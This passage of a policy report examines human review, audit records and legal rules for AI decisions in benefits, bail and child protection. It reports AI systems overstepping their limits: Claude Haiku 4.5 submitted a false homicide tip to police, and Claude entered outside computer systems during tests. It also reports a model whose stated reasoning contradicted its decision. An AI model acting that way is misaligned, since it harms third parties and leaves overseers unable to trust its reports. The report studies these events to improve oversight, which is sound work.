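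*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss appears again in research on newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did most of this review and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so individual figures may be wrong. The comparison with AI alone also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results.

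Combinations of people and AI did better in the newer studies when each handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, but the finding suggests that an agency might gain more by having software add up a claimant's income and a caseworker assess her illness than by having the caseworker recheck everything.

The way people interact with the AI may matter too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Talking to GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking to a much weaker model raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question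 that the AI got wrong, people with this advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so they do not prove that conversation explains the different results. Still, reviewers who can only approve or reject an AI's output are in a position more like that of the people in the older experiment.

As AI improves, it will outperform its reviewers on more tasks, and review will more often reduce average accuracy. An institution that keeps reviewers for those tasks needs a reason other than average accuracy, such as catching rare but catastrophic errors or giving the affected person someone to question.

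### When judges and caseworkers override a score

Bail decisions provide some of the best field evidence on overrides, because researchers can check whether released defendants broke the rules of their release. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if they had released the same number by following the algorithm.

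About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the score omitted. In a survey, these judges put more weight on factors such as substance abuse. The weaker judges became stricter with other defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

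*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a risk assessment in randomly chosen hearings. The judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases overall, and seeing it made no difference to the accuracy of the decisions. The assessment alone would have done worse than the judge, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended. Only one judge took part, so the trial is weak evidence about judges in general. But the two studies together suggest that a court should test its own judges and tool before deciding how easy overrides should be.

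Judges also have aims other than accuracy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges in Virginia gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. A test that measures only reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves another chance.

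Judges have not generally deferred to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's research review, *Man and Machine* (2026), found that the scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and found no evidence of over-reliance. The type of task may explain this. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a correct answer, while algorithm aversion appears more often in predictions about the future.

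Child protection offers stronger evidence that human discretion can help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had information from the call and could open the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had also analysed. But most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study does not show how workers would respond to much larger errors.

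In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another county. In some cases, teams of about five social workers could consult the tool's score but did not have to follow it. Children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the tool left them more time to consider how a family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool alone would have, but they could not test this directly because leaving the decision to the tool would have been illegal.

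In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, so they show that a score can improve human decisions, but they do not show that people catch a system's errors.

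### The arguments of Green and Elish

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human review can make a bad system more likely to survive. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which research suggests people do poorly. The requirement nevertheless reassures legislators and courts, so an agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, allowed judges to use COMPAS scores provided the score did not determine the sentence. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before a democratic body could approve the algorithm's use.

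The trials in child protection weaken Green's claim that people are poor at oversight. But his point about false reassurance still holds if officials assume that review works without testing it. In Michigan, investigators let through thousands of unemployment fraud findings that the state later reversed. Insurers have allegedly signed off on refusals in bulk, which raises the same concern.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that the person nearest to a failed system, such as its reviewer, takes the blame despite having had little control over it. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew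 stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A caseworker with 2.4 minutes per file could end up in a similar position. Her name is on the refusal, but she chose neither the software nor the workload. More powerful reviewers may be able to shift the blame to the system instead. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes the increase to judges facing less blame if a defendant reoffended after they had followed the recommendation.

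Neither argument shows that institutions should remove the reviewer. A social worker can ask why a child has stopped attending school, and a judge can show mercy that no risk score would justify. A reviewer also gives the person affected someone to question. Having to answer for decisions may improve the review, since research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to do so. But blaming the reviewer is fair only if the manager who set the workload and the official who bought the software are also held accountable.

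### Comparing review designs

Researchers have tested only some of the common ways to organise review, mostly with doctors. In one method, reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tried this with 46 doctors who answered questions about skin diseases. After the doctors saw the AI's answer and its sources, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

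Writing down an answer first did not protect doctors from bad advice. They switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the AI was wrong. The quality of the sources seemed to affect whether they switched. Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported the AI, but in only two of the other 25. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders and that each led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, though combining doctor and AI was not clearly better than the AI alone.

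The main benefit of having reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI's output may be that an institution can count how often the AI corrected them and how often it misled them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* also recommends recording the reader's first impression. But reviewers then have to work through the whole case themselves, which removes most of the time saving, so an agency might use this method only for refusals or for a random sample of cases.

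A warning about doubtful outputs takes less time. In another randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on scores from three other types of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The trial could not separate the effects of the two warnings. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light could give a reviewer false confidence.

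A second reader can help if the two readers miss different errors. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If both believe the same convincing errors, they may catch little more than 60%. The second reader should therefore work without seeing the first reader's conclusion, and preferably without seeing the AI's. A second signature adds nothing if neither person reads the file, as happened when drafts reached court dockets despite several levels of required review.

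To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, an institution can plant known errors in their queue and remove them before any decision takes effect. Airport security staff already see occasional fake threats on their screens. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in experiments that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. An agency should plant enough errors to get a useful estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since catching a wrong date does not show that someone would notice a missing medical letter.

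The evidence for limiting workloads is indirect. Studies link time pressure to automation bias, but none of the trials described here tested a limit on the number of cases. An agency can still work out a reasonable limit by timing a proper check. If one takes 12 minutes, a reviewer with six hours a day can check 30 cases, and one assigned 200 would have to sign off on most of them without a proper check.

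An agency that cannot afford enough reviewers could check a sample of decisions afterwards instead. With 100 hours of staff time, it can give 5,000 cases 72 seconds each or 300 cases 20 minutes each. The longer checks are better for estimating the error rate and finding the causes of mistakes, but nobody checks the other 4,700 people's cases. Sampling therefore works better for decisions the agency can reverse quickly, while refusals that could lead to someone losing their home need a proper check before they take effect.

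Reviewers also need the power to stop the system, because correcting one person's file doesn't stop the same fault from affecting the next person, as happened with Robodebt. The evidence for giving them this power comes from such failures rather than from trials. An agency could let any reviewer pause a category of decisions after finding, for example, three similar errors in a week, and require someone outside the team that runs the software to approve the restart. Managers would have to accept some unnecessary pauses without penalising the reviewer, or reviewers would soon stop using the power.

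## What record does an audit or an appeal need?

Reviewers and tribunals can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they can find out how it reached a decision. They need a record that shows what input the system received, which version ran, what it did, who approved the result, which rule applied, and why the system reached that result.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether an agent followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for that judgment. Auditing is reconstructing events from the evidence. An agency can hire excellent auditors and still learn little if its system never saved the evidence. This definition of accountability is narrower than Busuioc's,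 which also requires that somebody face the consequences.

### One closed claim, a year later

Suppose an AI agent at a benefits agency closes a woman's claim because her savings appear to be $17,200, and the limit is $16,000. The agent has read her claim form, two bank statements, a letter from her employer, and a letter identifying $2,500 of the savings as a back payment of benefits, which doesn't count toward the limit. It has also searched an earnings database and the agency's payment records, but the payment search found nothing because the agent used her former surname. A caseworker approves the closure. The woman appeals, and by the time a tribunal hears the case a year later, the agency has replaced the model.

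| Question | Entry in the record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The five documents, with the time each arrived | Whether the agent had her letter about the back payment |
| What did the agent see? | The exact text of both queries and their results | Whether the payment was missing from the database or the agent searched for the wrong name |
| Which version ran? | The versions of the model and other software, the settings and the agency's instructions | Which other claims went through the same system |
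| What did it do? | Every step in order, including failed searches and second attempts | Whether the agent also tried her current surname |
| Who approved it? | The caseworker's name, the time of approval and what the screen showed | Whether the caseworker saw her letter or only a summary |
| Which rule applied? | The text of the savings rule on that day | Whether back payments counted at the time |
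| Why? | The calculation, with each figure linked to its source | Why the $2,500 stayed in the total |

With these entries, the tribunal can see the wrong surname in the query, subtract $2,500 from $17,200, and restore the claim because $14,700 is below the limit. It doesn't need the old model to do this. Running the search again might not reproduce the error, because staff may have corrected her name since. The agency can then look for other claims in which the same version searched under a former surname.

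A single missing entry can make a rule impossible to check. If the agency requires a caseworker's approval before any claim is closed, an auditor can normally tell whether staff followed the rule. If the software never stored approvals, the auditor can't tell for any claim, whatever else the software stored. Nian and colleagues therefore treat "undecidable" as a separate result.

The tribunal also has to know that nobody changed the record after the appeal arrived. Software can help by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on its content c and on the previous fingerprint:

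hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

If someone deletes the failed search, that fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An agency that controls the whole log could still recompute the chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every night. Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it.

### How well can current software keep such a record?

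Nian and colleagues tested tools for use before, during and after an agent's work. Their pre-deployment scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept input from an AI model without checking it. This is indirect evidence about records, since a project can have secure tools and poor logs, or the reverse.

A program called Aegis checks each of an AI agent's actions before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

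The false alarms could be a bigger burden than the delay. The agent in the example took at least eight actions: five readings, two queries and the closure. If false alarms were independent, about 9% of such claims would have at least one. An agency with 60,000 decisions a month would then handle about 5,500 interruptions, although it could probably lower the rate by adjusting the checks to its own work.

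The third tool is meant to identify which of several agents wrote each part of a text when the logs are gone. It uses hidden statistical patterns that the agents leave in their wording. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 21% to 24% in a separate test with all agent identifiers removed. That is too low to decide who was responsible, and Nian and colleagues do not consider the method a substitute for good logs.

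The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of one working system. They list six problems that remain open:

- predicting from a program's code what it will fail to record
- deciding what minimum information about its origin, version and permissions an add-on tool must carry
- tracing responsibility through a chain of agents, when current software mostly identifies the one that acted last
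- checking rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on revealing anything that could identify a customer
- recovering evidence after someone has deliberately tried to destroy it
- combining partial records that different organisations hold

The last problem already affects ordinary agencies, because the agency, its model supplier and the owner of an outside database may each hold part of the record.

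### When the stated reason is not the cause

The hardest question to answer is why a model gave the answer it did, because its stated reasons may not be what produced that answer. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a test of insurance appeals in which one system wrote a long plan that correctly found that a patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, but then approved the treatment anyway.

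In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests checking every citation in an explanation against the file and testing the claimed reasons on similar cases. The agency could rerun the model on the closed claim with the back payment included in the search result and everything else unchanged. If the model still closed the claim, the savings limit was probably not the real cause. The agency would need to run the test several times because the model's answers may vary.

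Human officials also rationalise, as some judges in the war crimes experiment seem to have done. But a lawyer can question an official under oath and compare the answers with emails and notes from the time, and an official who lies risks punishment. A model asked to explain a decision again just generates more text, and it faces no such punishment if the explanation is false.

One advantage of a model over an official is that it can decide a case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. This test needs the version that made the original decision, so an agency should require its supplier to keep old versions available for as long as people can appeal. If the supplier refuses, the agency can run these tests on a sample of decisions while the model is still in use.

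Even knowing what caused a decision would not show that it was lawful. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a benefit refusal that depended mainly on age and employment history. A list of those factors describes the model's statistics but does not establish that the agency was entitled to use those factors.

Appeals and audits therefore need different information. The woman can win her appeal by proving that her countable savings were $14,700, regardless of why the model closed her claim. An auditor who suspects that the system disadvantages people who have changed their names has to find the cause, and would compare many cases rather than rely on one explanation.

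### Building the record into the decision

Seck proposes that institutions create the record as part of the decision process instead of assembling it from logs afterwards. Seck's system, Cognitive Core, divides a decision into steps of nine types, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging a draft conclusion. Each step produces output in a fixed format, which the software adds to a hash-chained record. A final step determines how much human review the case needs. Some cases go ahead automatically, some go ahead with a 10% chance of a later check, and others stop until a person acts.

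Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to pay for treatment and compared it with two simpler ways of prompting a model.

| | Cognitive Core | Single prompt | Plan, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in Seck's summary | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct decisions in the case-by-case results | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Cases stopped for a person | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Cognitive Core still did best after this correction, and it held both of its wrong decisions for human review. Seck puts more weight on that second result than on accuracy, because the simpler methods' errors would all have taken effect unnoticed. But the comparison favours Cognitive Core, since Seck describes no way for the simpler methods to request a review. Seck acknowledges that a system that held every case for review would also have no unnoticed errors.

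Only four cases went ahead without mandatory review. All four decisions were correct, but with so few cases, the true error rate for this kind of case could be as high as 53%. Seck also chose the cases to expose the weaknesses that the design addresses. The test therefore shows that the design can work, but not how often it would.

The steps in the record are useful mainly because someone can check each one separately. The software also calculates some warning signs itself, such as the share of requested sources that returned data. In the closed claim, that share would have been six out of seven, which could have prompted a caseworker to look at the failed search. However, much of the record is text the model wrote at each step. Splitting an explanation into nine types of step makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons caused the decision.

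### Should courts defer to audited systems?

Caputo proposes requiring American agencies that rely on AI for a decision to add a "Model and System Dossier", covering the system as a whole, to the official file that courts review. The dossier would describe the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and monitoring, and the explanations it can produce. It would also list every change to the system, the officials responsible, and any information the supplier keeps secret.

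If the agency kept this dossier, met set standards for testing and monitoring, and had an independent body verify both, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed. The proposal's main attraction is that judges, who can't evaluate an AI model themselves, could rely on one audit in thousands of cases. Caputo accepts that it would fail if audits became more expensive as fast as the systems became more complex.

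The woman whose claim the agent closed would need the record of her own case as well as a dossier. The dossier might have shown that the system was right in 99% of test cases, but it would not have shown that the agent searched for the wrong name in her case.

The presumption also depends on the quality of the audit. A court that deferred to Amsterdam's welfare model after its early tests would have deferred to a bad system. Post Office branch managers faced a similar presumption about Horizon and lacked the evidence to rebut it. Caputo's dossier would give challengers some of the evidence they need, but a claimant without an expert might not be able to use it. A safer rule would apply the presumption only to general questions about the system and drop it once a claimant showed an error in her own case.

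Caputo would also require agencies to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects when a new version of a model significantly changes outcomes, reasons or the people affected. Agencies could test for this by running both versions on the same old claims. If, among 1,000 claims, 30 approvals became refusals and 30 refusals became approvals, the approval rate would stay the same but 60 decisions would change. Agencies should count changed decisions as well as compare the totals.

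### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

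The police had a copy of the tip for all of those 81 days and did not know that an AI model had written it. In a benefits case, a delay that long could make someone lose the chance to appeal. Under the three-month limit in the Quebec arbitration case, for example, a party who learned of an error after 81 days would have had less than two weeks to challenge it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A detailed log would not have been enough to show that the model had broken a rule, because deciding whether a submission is "destructive" requires judgment. Software can easily detect every form that an agent submits, so a rule that held every form for approval would have stopped the false tip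 before the police received it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar incidents as minimal and says the company notified each agency involved. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both can be right, since the tip did little harm partly because the website had treated it as spam.

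A company can miss an incident even when it searches its logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered outside computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious.

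A benefits agency could avoid much of this searching by choosing in advance which events should alert staff immediately, such as a closure after a search that found nothing. It should also set a deadline for telling the people affected, because a claimant can't appeal an error that only the agency knows about.

### What full records cost

Storing the records would probably cost less than keeping old models available. If each decision needed 20 megabytes, mostly for scanned documents, an agency with 60,000 decisions a month would add 14.4 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, six years of records would cost about $1,700 a month to store. Keeping the models could cost much more, especially if the agency depends on a supplier that would rather retire them.

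A full record makes privacy harder to protect. The record of the closed claim contains bank statements and a letter from an employer, and other claims would include medical reports. Anyone who broke into the archive could take the private papers of hundreds of thousands of people. A full record also tracks caseworkers, and managers could use the approval data to push them to work faster rather than to check whether they had time to read the files.

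Nian and colleagues suggest recording only what particular rules require, hiding sensitive details, encrypting records and keeping fingerprints of some data instead of the data itself. They acknowledge they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. If the agency hid the transactions on the woman's bank statements, for example, it would also hide the back payment that proves her case. If it kept only a fingerprint of a statement, she could prove her copy was genuine, but nobody could recover the statement if she had lost that copy.

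An agency can reduce these risks by restricting access, logging who opens each file, and deleting documents once nobody can use them in a dispute. If it can reclaim a payment for five years, it should keep the evidence for at least that long. Otherwise, claimants may have to prove their case with their own old records, as Robodebt recipients did.

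## What does the law require, and can oversight bodies keep up?

Agencies and companies have little reason to keep costly records or test a system thoroughly unless someone can make them. Several governments have written general rules for AI in important decisions, in addition to the special rules for medical devices, banks and courts. But as of December 2026, the EU's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 law before it took effect. The US and Canadian governments have rules in force for their own agencies, but compliance is patchy.

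### Six sets of rules

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, hiring, policing, asylum, assistance to judges and decisions about public benefits. The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions in the EU, and the SCHUFA ruling applied it to credit scores. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a specific law authorises them. The UK inherited this rule and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British organisations now need to meet one of the three conditions only if they use sensitive data such as health records, but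 people can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

The White House budget office (OMB) issued a memorandum in April 2025 on "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. Canada has had a directive on automated decisions since 2019 and amended it in June 2025. Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

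| Rule | Who is covered | What must happen before use | What the affected person can demand | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of listed high-risk systems | Risk management, testing, documentation and registration | An explanation of the system's role in the decision | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone making fully automated decisions with serious effects | One of three legal grounds | Usually a human, a chance to give their view, and a challenge | National data protection authorities |
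| UK Act of 2025 | As in the GDPR, where no person is meaningfully involved | A lawful basis, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Information, a human, a chance to give their view, and a challenge | The data protection regulator |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies, except intelligence bodies | Testing and an impact assessment | Human review and an appeal, "when appropriate" | Each agency's chief AI officer, and OMB |
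| Canadian directive | About 97 federal institutions | A published impact assessment, and expert review of riskier systems | An explanation and the existing routes of appeal | The Treasury Board |
| Colorado's new law | Users of tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers | Notice | An explanation, correction of data and human review | The attorney general |

Several of these rules don't cover the kind of simple software behind some of the worst failures in benefits. OMB and the AI Act both define AI in a way that leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, which would probably exclude software like Robodebt or MiDAS. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any fully automated decision, however simple the software. Canada's directive also covers rule-based systems that replace human judgment, but it exempts plain calculations, and an official might argue that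 averaging someone's income is one.

### One fraud-ranking tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a benefits agency receives 60,000 claims a month and buys a machine-learning model that gives each claim a fraud score. Investigators check the 600 claims with the highest scores and decide what to do about each one. The agency keeps paying claimants during the check.

In the EU, the agency must first determine whether the tool is on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to that part of the list, includes systems that determine whether people are legitimately entitled to benefits. Elsewhere, the guidance excludes systems that only choose which official will assess a claim, because they do not evaluate the claim itself. The tool more likely belongs on the list, because a fraud score estimates whether someone is entitled to the money, though the agency could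 argue that it only directs investigators' attention.

The AI Act also exempts some listed systems, including those that only do a preparatory task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A fraud score does this, so the agency could not claim the exemption by calling the tool preparatory. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on applying the list and its exemptions, with comments open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

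The compliance deadline also depends on the launch date. A tool that goes live on 2 December 2027 must comply at once. If it launches a day earlier and its design does not change significantly, the agency has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Article 22 would probably not apply in the meantime, because an investigator makes the final decision. It could apply if investigators drew strongly on the scores, as lenders did in the SCHUFA case, or if the agency stopped payments automatically after a flag, as the Dutch tax authority did.

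Under the American memorandum, OMB presumes that AI used for fraud detection in government services is high-impact, but only if it serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect. An official could record in writing that the tool is not high-impact because investigators reach their own conclusions. But the tool's score is the main reason the agency investigates one person and not another. Whether the investigation itself has a significant effect would depend on what it involves, such as delayed payments or home visits.

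If the tool is high-impact, the agency must test it, assess its effects, and monitor it after launch. Someone in the agency who did not develop the tool must review the assessment. The agency must also train staff and offer people a timely human review. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the tool or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. A small, short pilot is exempt from the full requirements, but the agency should still follow them where feasible.

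Canada's rules leave much less doubt about which systems they cover. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that gives an officer a score or recommendation during a decision, even if the officer makes the final decision. The guide lists estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as an example, and pilots that affect real clients are also covered. But the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit. A tool that is covered in one department could therefore be exempt in the agency most like the Dutch tax authority.

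The Canadian agency then has to answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the risk answers into a score out of 169, and the percentage determines which of four impact levels applies. Suppose the fraud tool scores 92, or 54%, which puts it in Level III because that level starts at 51%. If the agency earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it can deduct 15% from its risk score, which lowers the score to about 78, or 46%, and moves the fraud tool to Level II.

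At Level III, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a person to make the final decision and the head of the department to approve the system. Level II required neither. Good safeguards may justify lighter treatment, but under the instructions, staff who do not know the correct answer must choose the lowest-scoring one. If the team could not answer questions worth ten points, the tool's score would fall from 92 to 82, and the tool would drop to Level II. An unknown answer should instead receive the highest score until someone finds the correct one.

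The Canadian text was stronger on evidence. Departments had to obtain and keep every released version of a supplier's software, and retain the right to test it for an audit or court case. A tribunal could then find out how an old version would have treated a claim with one fact changed. The AI Act requires users to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. A British disability benefit case takes more than a year to get from claim to tribunal judgment, so an agency with similar delays could have deleted the log before the hearing if it kept logs only for the minimum period.

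### When the label is "advisory"

The American test depends on how much weight the output carries, while Article 22 depends on whether a person is really involved. Colorado's law applies if a tool "materially influences" a decision, which the National Law Review describes as playing a meaningful role in it. These tests are sensible in principle, since a spelling checker should not need an impact assessment. But the organisation that wants to avoid the duties is usually the first to judge how much its staff rely on the tool.

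An agency should test whether a tool influences decisions before deciding that it is only advisory. In the fraud example, the agency could mix 300 randomly chosen claims with the 600 high-scoring ones, without telling investigators which were which. If investigators found problems at similar rates in both groups when they could not see the scores, but penalised far more of the high-scoring group when they could, the scores would be influencing their decisions.

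### Who has complied?

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet OMB's requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies soon afterwards what they had done, and several did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance information for 90 high-impact uses and had retired another four or returned them to development, which suggests a large agency can do the compliance work.

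Other agencies had gaps. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories. Health and Human Services includes the agency that runs Medicare and its WISeR experiment. OMB presumes that AI that allocates care in public insurance is high-impact.

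Some agencies removed the duties by reclassifying tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may have been correct, because an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision. Hardly any agency used a waiver, which an official has to justify, report to OMB and renew every year. Agencies may have needed few waivers because they complied well, or they may have found it easier to reclassify tools. An outside auditor would have to check a sample of the reclassified tools to tell which.

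Canadian federal bodies had published only 18 impact assessments by 2024, five years after the Directive on Automated Decision-Making began, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The government's first AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems, but the two numbers do not give a compliance rate because many of those systems are experiments or office tools that need no assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a statement of compliance for each system, and that departments record complaints and every case in which staff overrode a system.

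The register does little to help someone challenge a decision. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all its entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Entries describe what a system can do, who built it and where its data comes from, but generally omit how much discretion staff have and how they handle uncertain outputs. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability". Internal tools can still affect the public. A fraud score, for example, can lead to an investigation. Adding a line on which decisions each system influences and how to appeal against them would make the register more useful at little cost.

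The AI Act has no enforcement record for high-risk systems yet, but data protection law does, and the Dutch childcare case shows how late and weak enforcement can be. The regulator fined the finance minister eight years after the tax authority began using its risk model, and by the end of 2025 the government had spent about 2,500 times the fine on redress. Taxpayers also fund any fine on a ministry, so an early order to stop using the model would probably have been a stronger remedy.

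### The accountability lag

Even a well-written law needs people to apply it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that AI lets institutions make more decisions at little extra cost, but a disputed decision still requires someone with the time, authority and evidence to examine that case. In the essay's example, doctors using Cigna's PxDx program reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused. At that speed, a doctor could refuse 3,000 claims in an hour. If 5% of those patients appealed and each appeal took half an hour, reviewing the appeals would take 75 hours.

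The essay proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, review and correct decisions grows when its output grows. A simple model shows when this matters. If an institution makes N decisions a month, people dispute a share a of them, each dispute takes t hours, and reviewers have C hours available, the queue grows when

aNt > C.

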